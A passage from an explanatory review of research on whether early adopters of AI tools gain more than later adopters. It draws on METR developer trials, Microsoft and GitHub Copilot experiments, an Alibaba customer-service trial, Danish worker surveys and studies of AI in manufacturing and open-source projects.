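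Carneiro and colleagues could still use a more flexible curve to estimate the returns for men whom a small expansion would add. If a policy raised everyone's probability of attending college by the same number of percentage points, the men it added would gain 8.7% a year. Those added by a small change in tuition would gain 8.0%. But if the policy raised everyone's probability by the same proportion, the men it added would gain only 1.5%. The reason is the same as in the two offices. Most of these men would come from groups in which nearly everyone who wanted to attend already did. The standard instrumental-variable estimate of 9.5% would have been reasonably close for the first two policies but far too high for the third.

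The evidence that the curve falls is fairly good but not overwhelming. A joint test of whether the flexible curve is flat gave a p-value of 0.052, meaning that if it were flat, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The decline was clearest among the men most inclined to attend. The estimates are much less certain at the reluctant end, where the 95% confidence interval for the return of 1.5% runs from about −10% to 13%.

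## Whether people who gain more take up AI sooner

Carneiro and colleagues found that the men who would gain most from college were also the most inclined to go. Those men had years of school grades to judge themselves by, whereas people deciding whether to use AI have less information. Gains from AI will shrink for the same reason only if people adopt it partly because of the gains they expect, and those who expect to gain more than others actually do. There is good evidence that people act on their expectations, but much less evidence that those expectations are right.

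### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known test of whether people can predict how much time AI will save them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

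They expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Developers overestimated their gains from AI by an average of 43 percentage points, but those who gain more could still adopt it sooner, because the order of adoption depends on how their expectations compare. If every developer overestimated by the same 43 points, those with the most to gain would still be the keenest. Shared optimism would bring in extra users, including some whom AI slows down, without changing the order.

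There is less evidence on whether the developers could tell which tasks AI would help most. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but this shows only that they could tell long tasks from short ones. Someone who expected AI to cut the time for every task by exactly 24% could have done just as well.

The developers also had reasons other than speed for using AI. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues checked, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to, although nobody required it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and some said that they used it more than usual because they were in an experiment. If a preference for easier work is unrelated to speed gains, it weakens the link between gains and adoption, as adopting AI because it is fashionable does.

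### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the results unreliable, mainly because more developers had refused to take part.

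METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The difference between the groups means little, because the intervals overlap substantially and one group had only ten people.

In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI.

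Developers sort on expected gains when they decide whether to join the trial and which tasks to submit. Anyone who joins has to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. The more time they expect AI to save, the more they expect to lose, so the keenest developers stay away and those who join hold back the tasks where they expect AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI would save 10% on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 30% on average. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%.

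Studies of early adopters usually include too many keen AI users, while trials that make people work without AI include too few and so are likely to understate what keen users gain. METR therefore regards its estimates as a probable lower bound, though it thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks.

That argument assumes the developers were at least partly right about where AI helps. If their guesses were no better than chance, AI would help as much on average with the four tasks they held back as with the six they submitted, and the trial's estimate would be correct. Refusals show that people act on their expectations, which may still be wrong.

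The refusals may not even show that expectations of AI had risen, because METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who would have worked an afternoon without AI at the higher rate might refuse at the lower one, even if they expected the same benefit from AI. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations were the main cause, but it accepts that the pay cut probably contributed.

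### Did the developers expect to save time on the right tasks?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to check whether developers' expectations matched results. Across the whole sample, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

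This is the most direct evidence so far that programmers can tell where AI will help them, but it is weak. TFD uses a cutoff that was chosen after trying several and that produced a large difference, and it does not report how uncertain the estimates are. The one-hour cutoff also favors long tasks, since a task that takes 40 minutes by hand can't qualify however much AI speeds it up. AI may have helped more with long tasks regardless of what the developers expected.

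TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% saving. A rough correction for the missing developers and tasks raised the overall saving from 6% to 20%. The correction assumed that half the data were missing, and half of the calculation treated every developer as gaining as much as the one who gained most. TFD deliberately chose values to produce a large number, so 20% is better read as a guess at how much selection could matter than as an estimate of the true saving.

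METR has since tried a design that gives people less reason to refuse. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster, so nobody could hold back a task. Everyone also had AI, so nobody had to work by hand. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot measures what AI users gain from a better model, so it doesn't measure what non-users would gain by starting.

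### Why heavy users report larger gains

Surveys seem to provide simpler evidence of sorting. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. People who used AI more, or had used it longer, reported larger gains. We would expect this pattern if people who gain more also use AI more.

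However, people who believe in a tool will use it and praise it, whether or not they are right. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

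The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. That suggests a strong willingness to use AI, but the offer was hypothetical and the answers varied enormously. The figure is also a poor measure of productivity, because most of the value of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

Heavy users may also report larger gains because they have changed what they work on. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. Her old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6). But she still spends four hours on each activity, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull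 requests. That work would have taken 12 hours before, so the gain is 50% (12 ÷ 8).

Under simple assumptions, the increase in the value of her work lies between the two figures. If a survey asks how long her current work would take without AI, she will give the higher one. A long-standing user has had more time to rearrange her work than a newcomer, so her answer may overstate the gain by more. Some of the extra tasks may hardly be worth doing. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

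### Who tried a new tool at Microsoft

Company records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company was offering them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two coding agents controlled by typed commands. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. But they could see everyone who had access, so they could identify non-users without guessing, unlike researchers who study public code.

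Colleagues' behavior predicted first use most strongly. The researchers estimated each engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week, meaning the chance of trying it divided by the chance of not trying it. The odds were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. They were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the engineer's regular code-review partners had.

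This looks more like the epidemic model, in which people adopt a technology after hearing about it from others, than like a careful comparison of gains and costs. The two can be hard to tell apart, though, because engineers in the same part of the company often work on similar code and may all adopt an agent because it suits that code. Colleagues can also pass on accurate news about what the tool does well, which would strengthen the link between gains and adoption. The link becomes weaker if they pass on only enthusiasm or a manager's wish to see the tool used.

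Engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes that are added to the shared code once merged) than they otherwise would have, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers used the output of colleagues who never used the tools to predict what these engineers would have merged without them. When they tested a false rollout date three months earlier, they found an effect close to zero, as they should have. An event that affected only adopters after January could still have biased the result. The estimate measures the gain over older AI tools, because the engineers already had Copilot in their code editors.

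### A rough test of sorting

We can roughly test for sorting by comparing which engineers tried the tool with which ones gained most. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated each group's gain by comparing weeks when an engineer used an agent with weeks when the same engineer did not. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days. The table compares other groups with mid-level engineers, or with employees who had been at Microsoft for 5 to 15 years.

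| Group | Odds of trying Copilot CLI | Increase in merged pull requests | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineers | 13–14% lower | Larger | Reverse sorting |
| Employees in their first year | 11% higher | Larger | Sorting on gains |
| Employees of 15 years or more | About the same | Larger | Neither |
| More senior managers | About the same | Larger | Neither |

There is no consistent relationship between how much people gain from AI and how soon they take it up. The first-year result is doubtful because new employees merge more code as they settle in, with or without AI. The researchers excluded people who had started their jobs less than six months before first using an AI tool, but think this may not have been enough to remove the effect.

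The junior engineers' result is a better example of reverse sorting, but it would have little effect on the average. Suppose 5% of the mid-level engineers who have not yet tried the tool do so each week. If the odds were 14% lower for junior engineers, their weekly rate would be about 4.3%. After 16 weeks, 56% of the mid-level engineers and 51% of the junior ones would have tried it. If mid-level engineers gained 20%, junior engineers gained 30%, and the groups were equally large, the average gain would be 24.8% among users and 25% among everyone. Take-up would have to differ far more between the groups for the order of adoption to matter much.

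The test has several other limits. It measures gains only among people who used the tools, so we don't know what the junior engineers who stayed away would have gained, and they might have stayed away because the tool was no use to them. The odds are adjusted for differences such as colleagues' use and past output, so the gap in actual take-up between the groups may be larger or smaller. The adoption figures cover only one of the two tools included in the gains. Engineers may use agents more in weeks when they have easier work, so the researchers treat the link between heavier use and higher output as an association. Most importantly, comparing averages between groups can't detect sorting within each group.

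Continued use of a tool may be better evidence of gains than the decision to try it. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editor had 49% to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool, but 12% to 15% lower odds of using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar alternative to fall back on. On this reading, enthusiasm for AI determined who tried the tool, and those who gained less from switching gave it up. The busiest engineers, who had been creating at least two pull requests a week, were more likely both to try the tool and to keep using it. They had more work for an agent to do, so they may have gained more pull requests even if their percentage gain was ordinary.

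### Different use among people in similar jobs

Microsoft's engineers are an unusual group, but Bick and colleagues surveyed workers nationally. They compared take-up of generative AI with "exposure scores", which other researchers had produced to predict where it would affect work most. If people adopted AI wherever it could help, these scores should predict take-up well. Depending on which score was used, they accounted for 5% to 53% of the variation in take-up across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks.

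People tend to use AI more in jobs where it can do more of the work, but there are many exceptions. Clerical and administrative workers use it less than their exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills, or that privacy and compliance rules may hold them back. Workers with a lot of autonomy use AI more than predicted, perhaps because they face fewer barriers and gain more personally from producing more. Clerical workers could be late adopters with large gains, but exposure scores can't show this because they measure only whether AI could affect a job, not how much more a particular clerk would produce.

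Exposure scores also can't explain why people in the same job so often differ in whether they use generative AI. Bick and colleagues conclude from these differences that who adopts may matter as much as which tasks the technology assists. Some non-users may have tried it and found it didn't help. Others may face employer restrictions or lack training, as many Danish workers said they did. The survey can't show how many belong to each group, so it can't show whether later adopters would gain less than current users.

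### Giving up after a bad start

Even when a technology is easy to try, the people with the most to gain from it may fail to discover its value and stop using it. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*. They studied the web browsing of thousands of people in the six months after ChatGPT's launch and fitted a model of how users learn what it is worth to them. In the model, people use ChatGPT if they think it worthwhile, and they revise their opinion after each use, which gives them an imperfect signal of its value. If their opinion falls too low, they stop and receive no new signals that could change their mind, which Ma and colleagues call a belief trap.

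Suppose an AI assistant would save each of two workers an average of 10 minutes a task, but both expect to save only 2. One asks it for a summary, gets nonsense and loses 20 minutes. The other saves 20 minutes on her first attempt. If each then averages this first result with the original expectation, the unlucky worker expects to lose 9 minutes a task and gives up. The lucky one expects to save 11 and carries on, and further use will bring her estimate closer to the true 10. A researcher who surveys them later will find one user and one non-user, even though both would save the same amount of time on average by using the assistant.

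Lucky workers who overrate AI tend to discover their mistake because they keep using it. Unlucky workers who wrongly decide that AI is no use to them stop, so they don't find out that it would help. The non-users in this model therefore include people who would gain from AI, which weakens the link between gains and use even when a trial costs nothing.

The model can also produce reverse sorting. Ma and colleagues estimate that people without any college education, nonwhite people and people with weaker English gained more from each use of ChatGPT but were slower to revise their opinions. In simulations, slower learners were more likely to fall into the trap, and training that gave them more experience with the tool reduced the risk. But the model implies ordinary sorting for men, younger people and workers in more exposed occupations, who gained more from each use and also learned faster.

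These gains are estimates of how useful ChatGPT was to people, inferred from how they used it, rather than measurements of productivity. The estimates depend on how well the researchers' model describes the way people learn. The data also come from ChatGPT's first months. Some people who gave up then may never have tried the much better models available in late 2026. If so, their reluctance is weak evidence of what they would gain now.

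### Are experienced users better, or are they different people?

If unsuccessful users give up, those who remain will look skilled. This complicates a finding from the March report of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response, and attributed this to habits and strategies they had developed. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the sample was a million conversations from one week in February 2026, and people who had used Claude for at least six months did better even after Anthropic accounted for task type, model, country and use case. AI Native Landscape, a website that summarizes AI research, puts the remaining difference at 3 to 4 percentage points.

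Since the comparison accounts for the model, the difference could reflect practice or a lasting advantage among early users, like the gap between the 2025 and 2026 adopters in the earlier example. But dropout alone could produce a gap of this size. In a group of 100 new users, suppose half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If nobody improves over six months but half of the less successful group gives up, the 75 people who remain average 73.3%, so they look 3.3 points better than the next batch of newcomers.

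If practice explains the gap, newcomers should catch up within months. If early users were better suited to Claude from the start, newcomers won't catch up, and an average based on early users will be too high for them. If dropout explains it, the next batch may do as well as the first did, but an estimate based on long-standing users will overstate what a new user can expect. Anthropic could separate these three explanations by following people from their first conversation and keeping those who quit in the comparison, though this would still measure success rates, not productivity gains.

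## Whether gains fall as take-up widens

If take-up depends strongly on how much each person stands to gain, users should gain less on average at 80% take-up than at 30%, and people who need the most persuading should gain least. Evidence on this comes from several large trials run by companies, from employers that encouraged AI to different degrees, and from factories and software projects that adopted it at different times.

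### Three trials of GitHub Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes trials of GitHub Copilot at three companies in 2022 and 2023, when it only suggested code as a developer typed. Each company randomly chose which developers could use it, or which could use it first. The researchers counted pull requests and used the random offer as an instrument to estimate the mean gain among developers who tried Copilot because their employer offered it (the local average treatment effect, or LATE).

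| Company | Developers | Form of the offer | Take-up among those with access | Increase in pull requests per user (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Emails | 8.5% after two weeks, 42.5% after reminders | 27% (± 25 points) |
| Accenture | 320 | Emails, training and encouragement from managers | Just over 60% | 18% (± 37 points) |
| An electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Invitations in random order over about six weeks | Roughly 60 to 70% | 54% (± 84 points) |

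Combining the three trials gives a gain of 26%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The effect of being offered access was much smaller. Before the control groups also got access, it was 3.9% at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture, and neither figure is statistically significant.

Accenture had higher take-up than Microsoft and a lower estimated gain, as sorting on gains would predict. But the margins of error are so wide that the difference in gains could easily be due to chance. The two companies also differed in other ways, since most of the Microsoft developers worked in the United States and the Accenture developers worked in Southeast Asia.

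Microsoft's reminders offer a better comparison in principle, because they brought in developers at the same company who were more reluctant. Few people signed up until Microsoft sent two further emails in February 2023. There were too few users before then to measure their gain precisely, so we can't tell whether the second wave gained less. The 27% estimate gives most weight to weeks when take-up differed most between the treatment and control groups, such as those in March, before the company opened Copilot to the control group in April. Most of the users it describes therefore probably needed a reminder.

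Cui and colleagues also estimated the gain among everyone who adopted Copilot, by comparing changes in adopters' output with changes in other developers' output. The estimate was 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% from the random offer, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the people who respond to an offer may be those with the most to gain at Microsoft and those with less to gain at Accenture. But adopters may also have been getting busier or less busy for other reasons, and the gaps are small relative to the margins of error.

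### Who counts as a user

Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts emails and documents and summarizes meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of it at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave licenses to a random half. Over 90% of the workers with a license tried Copilot at least once, but the average license holder used it in only 41% of weeks.

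Offering workers Copilot reduced the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. If everyone who ever tried Copilot counts as a user, the saving is about 1.4 hours per user. Dillon and colleagues instead count only people who used it in at least half of the weeks, and estimate that they saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time the average worker had been spending on email.

The larger figure attributes the whole effect to regular users. Suppose that of every 100 people with a license, 36 become regular users and 55 use it occasionally, and that the occasional users each save 0.3 hours a week. They account for 16.5 of the 130 hours saved, so the regular users save about 3.2 hours each, not 3.6. The definition matters even more when comparing studies. If one study divides the hours saved by the number of regular users and a later one divides them by the number of people who have tried the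 tool, the gain could appear to fall from 3.6 hours to 1.4 even if nobody's gain has changed.

The Copilot gains were measured among volunteers at firms that wanted to be early adopters, and the firms may have picked people who seemed well suited to the tool. Hours spent on email are also a poor measure of output. Workers with Copilot may have finished their documents somewhat faster, but they spent as long in meetings as before.

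Average use varied from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Use may have been low at some firms because the tool was less helpful there, which could bias a comparison of the offer's effect at firms with high and low use. People's employer predicted their use much better than their earlier work patterns did, and Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management practices explain part of this.

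The trial also gives a reason why gains might rise with take-up. Users relied more on Copilot's email features at firms where few people used it, and more on its meeting features at firms where many did. The meeting features may be more valuable when colleagues use them too, in which case each new user would make the tool more useful to the others. The trial could hardly test this, because the typical participant had only one close coworker with a license. Workers with more licensed close coworkers did not change their habits much more than the rest.

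### More use or larger gains

An offer can have a larger effect on junior workers because more of them use the tool, because each user gains more, or both. If nobody in the control group has access,

effect of the offer = take-up × gain among users

In an invented example, an offer raises output by 3% among senior workers and 6% among junior ones. The 6% gain could arise in several ways.

| | Take-up | Gain among users | Effect of the offer |
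|---|---|---|---|
| Senior workers | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Junior workers, if they only use it more | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Junior workers, if they only gain more | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Junior workers, if both are true | 40% | 15% | 6% |

If junior workers use the tool more than senior workers but gain no more from it, the average gain among users will stay at 10% as senior workers' use catches up. If junior workers also gain more from the tool, the average will fall.

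In Microsoft's trial of GitHub Copilot, offering developers the tool raised pull requests by 15% among those who had joined the company more recently and lowered them by 5% among the others. Cui and colleagues caution that the newer developers may have used Copilot more, gained more from using it, or both. Greater use is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because if both groups gained equally from using Copilot, lower take-up among longer-serving developers would make the effect on them smaller, not negative. The estimated gains per user were 39% for newer developers and 13% for the others, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

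Those gains also depend partly on how much people used the tool. Cui and colleagues count developers as users from the first time they try Copilot, even if they later give it up, and longer-serving developers were more likely to do so. Their 13% gain may therefore understate how much Copilot helped those who kept using it.

Even if the estimates are exactly right, differences in take-up by length of service would hardly affect the average gain. By the end of the study period, 81.6% of newer developers and 72.1% of the others had tried Copilot. If the two groups are equally large, users gain 26.8% on average, compared with 26% if everyone used it. These differences may not be stable, since junior engineers were slightly less likely than mid-level ones to try a new coding agent in Microsoft's 2026 rollout.

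A trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba distinguishes more clearly between using AI and gaining from it. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents who answered complaints by text chat, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Agents with access used the assistant in 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of them never used it.

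Access to the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Using it in every chat, rather than in none, is estimated to reduce that time by 27.6% and raise ratings by 0.18 points. Customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so better ratings did not mean that agents solved more problems.

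Newer agents and those with lower ratings before the trial used the assistant more. The table compares the lowest-rated fifth of agents with the highest-rated fifth.

| | Lowest-rated agents | Highest-rated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chats in which they used AI | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Reduction in time to identify the problem: effect of the offer | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Reduction in time to identify the problem: effect of use in every chat | 15.5% | 16.7% |
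| Change in rating: effect of the offer | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Change in rating: effect of use in every chat | +2.14 | −1.51 |

Being offered the assistant sped up the lowest-rated agents more than the top-rated ones, but only because they used it more. Both groups gained about the same from using it, while agents in the middle gained most, at 37%. If later adopters resemble the top-rated agents, the average gain in speed might change little.

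The pattern is different for ratings. The lowest-rated agents used the assistant more and gained more from it. The top agents used it less, and their ratings fell when they used it, possibly because they spent longer away in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. Persuading the top agents to use the assistant more would therefore lower the average gain in ratings, or even do harm.

The ratings results may overstate the contrast, however. Agents with an unusually bad month tend to do better the next month with or without AI, and those with an unusually good one tend to do worse. Comparing agents with and without the assistant in the same group should correct for this. But the lowest-rated agents with access improved by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect of being offered the assistant, which implies that similar agents without access did not improve. The same arithmetic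 implies that the best agents without access improved slightly, when their ratings would be expected to fall. The estimates may therefore include some of the ordinary drift back toward the average.

The participants made up 15.6% of the platform's official agents, and the company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended. Ni and colleagues did not measure the effect on longer-serving agents. If those agents respond like the best of the new ones, the wider rollout would have improved ratings less than the trial did.

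### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

A lottery for access normally produces one level of take-up, which gives no information about people who decline. Differences in how strongly employers encourage AI use could reveal more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Employers encouraged about 43% of them to use chatbots, and often also provided training or an in-house chatbot.

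Among workers of similar age, experience and occupation, 47% had used a chatbot for work if their employer did not encourage it, and 83% if their employer did. Daily use was 8% without encouragement and 21% with it. The gap in use between men and women was 12 percentage points without encouragement and 5 with it, so encouragement increased women's use more than men's. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots also reported more benefits, such as saving time or doing better work, with increases of 10 to 40% depending on the benefit.

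Where chatbot use was encouraged, more people used chatbots and the average gain among users was higher. Humlum and Vestergaard use a Roy model to explain how this can happen even if the additional users gain less. If encouragement only made chatbots easier to adopt, it would bring in people with smaller gains and lower the average among users. Since the average was higher, they suggest that encouragement mainly increased what people gained, by more than enough to offset the smaller gains of the additional users.

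That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that people with larger gains adopt first. The table applies three possible curves to Danish levels of take-up. For each curve, it shows how far encouragement must have raised users' gains to produce the smallest reported difference, 10%. The falling curve comes from the earlier worked example with equal costs.

| How gains vary with reluctance | Gain among users at 47% take-up | Gain among users at 83% take-up if encouragement only adds users | Rise in users' own gains needed to explain a 10% difference |
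|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 20 to 0 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 44% |
| The same for everyone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10% |
| Rise from 7.6 to 12.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 | None |

So the Danish results are consistent with strong sorting on gains if encouragement is very effective, and with mild reverse sorting if encouragement only adds users. Humlum and Vestergaard do not try to separate the two effects. They note that this would require further assumptions, or something that made adoption easier or harder without changing its benefits.

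The comparison has other weaknesses. Employers did not encourage workers at random, and the gains are workers' own estimates. Firms whose work suits chatbots may be more likely to encourage their use. Results were similar after adjusting for the firm's age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Enthusiasts might also be more likely to notice or remember encouragement. To check this, Humlum and Vestergaard instead used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy, and most of the results were similar.

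The combined effect may be enough for an employer deciding whether to run the whole program. It suggests that average benefits need not shrink as use widens if the employer also trains people.

### A 44% loss in American manufacturing

The largest apparent difference between keen and marginal adopters comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 to study AI that forecasts sales, plans maintenance, finds defects with cameras and controls robots. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021. The researchers used each plant's answers to build an index of how intensively it used AI.

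Among otherwise similar plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use were 1.33% less productive, after accounting for labor, equipment and other inputs. When McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. They attribute the larger loss to marginal adopters, plants that used AI more intensively only because a particular barrier was absent. More committed adopters would have done so even if they had faced that barrier.

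A survey asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12% named a lack of AI expertise, and the instrument is whether a manager did not name it. McElheran and colleagues argue that, once they adjust for management practices, workers' education and other digital technology, AI skills affect productivity only by making AI easier to adopt. They compare plants that did and did not report the problem, and divide the difference in productivity by the difference in AI use.

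That second difference was small. Plants that did not report a lack of expertise used AI about 8% more, which appears to mean 0.08 standard deviations on the index. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any flaw in the instrument. If the two groups of plants differed in productivity by 1% for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimated effect would change by about 12 percentage points.

For example, a manager who has never thought seriously about AI has no reason to complain about a lack of AI expertise. If managers who do complain tend to run ambitious, productive plants, the other plants would look worse, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

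McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument on workshops that make small custom orders and on single-plant firms, where AI skills should matter less. In both groups, plants without a reported skills gap did not use more AI than plants with one, and their productivity did not differ significantly. This supports the instrument, although ambitious managers might also matter less in those plants.

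The marginal adopters were only about 3% of the plants studied. They were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants and to use cloud computing, but 60% less likely to be highly digitized. Such plants plausibly lacked good data and struggled. Even so, a 44% loss is enormous, and there is no similarly careful estimate for the keenest adopters. The 1.33% can't serve as one, because errors in measuring AI use shrink it and well-managed plants may make AI look less harmful than it is. The study is therefore better evidence that some marginal adopters did badly than that keen adopters did much better.

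The losses may also be temporary. Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster through 2021 in employment, sales and output per worker than firms that used it less. McElheran and colleagues see this as the upward part of the J-curve. But these figures cover only firms that survived, and some of those AI hurt most may have closed. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also gave up management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers, which could account for about half of their loss.

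A J-curve can be mistaken for sorting on gains, where the plants that benefit most adopt first. Suppose every plant loses 10% in its first year with AI and gains 5% by its fourth. A researcher who visits in year four will find the first adopters gaining 5% and that year's newcomers losing 10%, even though all the plants are identical.

These results may not carry over to generative AI. The surveys predate ChatGPT, and the systems they cover often require a plant to collect data, rearrange production and buy equipment. Chatbots are easier to try and to abandon, so reluctant users are unlikely to suffer losses on this scale. Companies that rebuild a whole process around generative AI are a closer match, since they too may disrupt one that worked.

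### Why gains from Cursor faded

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It dated adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared in a project's code, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. In the first month after adoption, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, the increase had disappeared.

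Smaller gains among later users would not by themselves explain the decline, because He and colleagues measured each project's total output, not the average gain per user. The developer who sets up Cursor is probably the keenest person on the project, and colleagues who start later may gain less, but any gain still adds to the total. Suppose five developers each write 1,000 lines a month, and one of them writes 5,000 more with Cursor, which doubles the total to 10,000. If two colleagues then start using it and write 500 more lines each, the average gain per user falls from 5,000 lines to 2,000, but the project's total rises to 11,000. For the total to fall back toward 5,000, the first user would have to lose the original gain or stop using Cursor, or the newcomers would have to write far less than before.

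A changing mix of projects is not a convincing explanation either. The projects that adopted first have the longest records after adoption, so if keen adopters gained more, the later months should look better rather than worse.

He and colleagues offer a different explanation. After adoption, automated checks produced 30% more warnings about possible faults, and the code became 41% more complex. Both increases persisted, and further analysis suggested they slowed later work. If so, the gain faded within the same projects, and later adopters could expect the same quick rise and fall. The data do not show who used Cursor or how often, so some of the fading could also reflect developers losing interest.

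*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used similar methods to study projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. Commits rose by 36% in the 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, they rose by 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 3% gain is what a second AI tool added in projects that already used one, while the 36% gain came in projects that adopted AI later. The 3% therefore does not show that non-users have little to gain, since the projects in that group may already have had most of the benefit. To compare early and late adopters, we would need to know what those projects gained from their first tool, which Agarwal and colleagues do not report. The projects with earlier AI tools were also more popular and busier, so reviewers may have had less room to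 accept more code.

### Which way the evidence points

The clearest signs of falling gains are customer ratings at Alibaba and the losses in manufacturing, but the ratings may partly reflect luck evening out, and the estimate of the losses depends on a fragile instrument. The Danish results are evidence against falling gains only if encouragement did little to raise users' own gains. The evidence doesn't rule out a modest decline as use of generative AI widens, and the trials are too imprecise to detect one.

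| Study | Whose gain | Direction as take-up widens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Developers who tried GitHub Copilot because of an offer | Cannot tell | Newer developers may gain more, but the difference could be chance |
| Dillon and colleagues | Volunteers who used Microsoft 365 Copilot regularly because of an offer | Cannot tell | Firms with high and low use differ in other ways |
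| Ni and colleagues, speed | New customer-service agents who used AI because they had access | Roughly flat between the lowest- and highest-rated agents | Agents in the middle gained most |
| Ni and colleagues, customer ratings | The same agents | Falling | Some of the contrast may be ordinary drift toward the average |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users, with and without encouragement | Rising in reported benefits | Encouragement may add users and also raise their gains |
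| McElheran and colleagues | Plants that used more AI because they did not lack expertise | Falling | Doubtful instrument, temporary losses and older technology |
| He and colleagues | Open-source projects that adopted Cursor | Cannot tell | Gains faded over time within the same projects |
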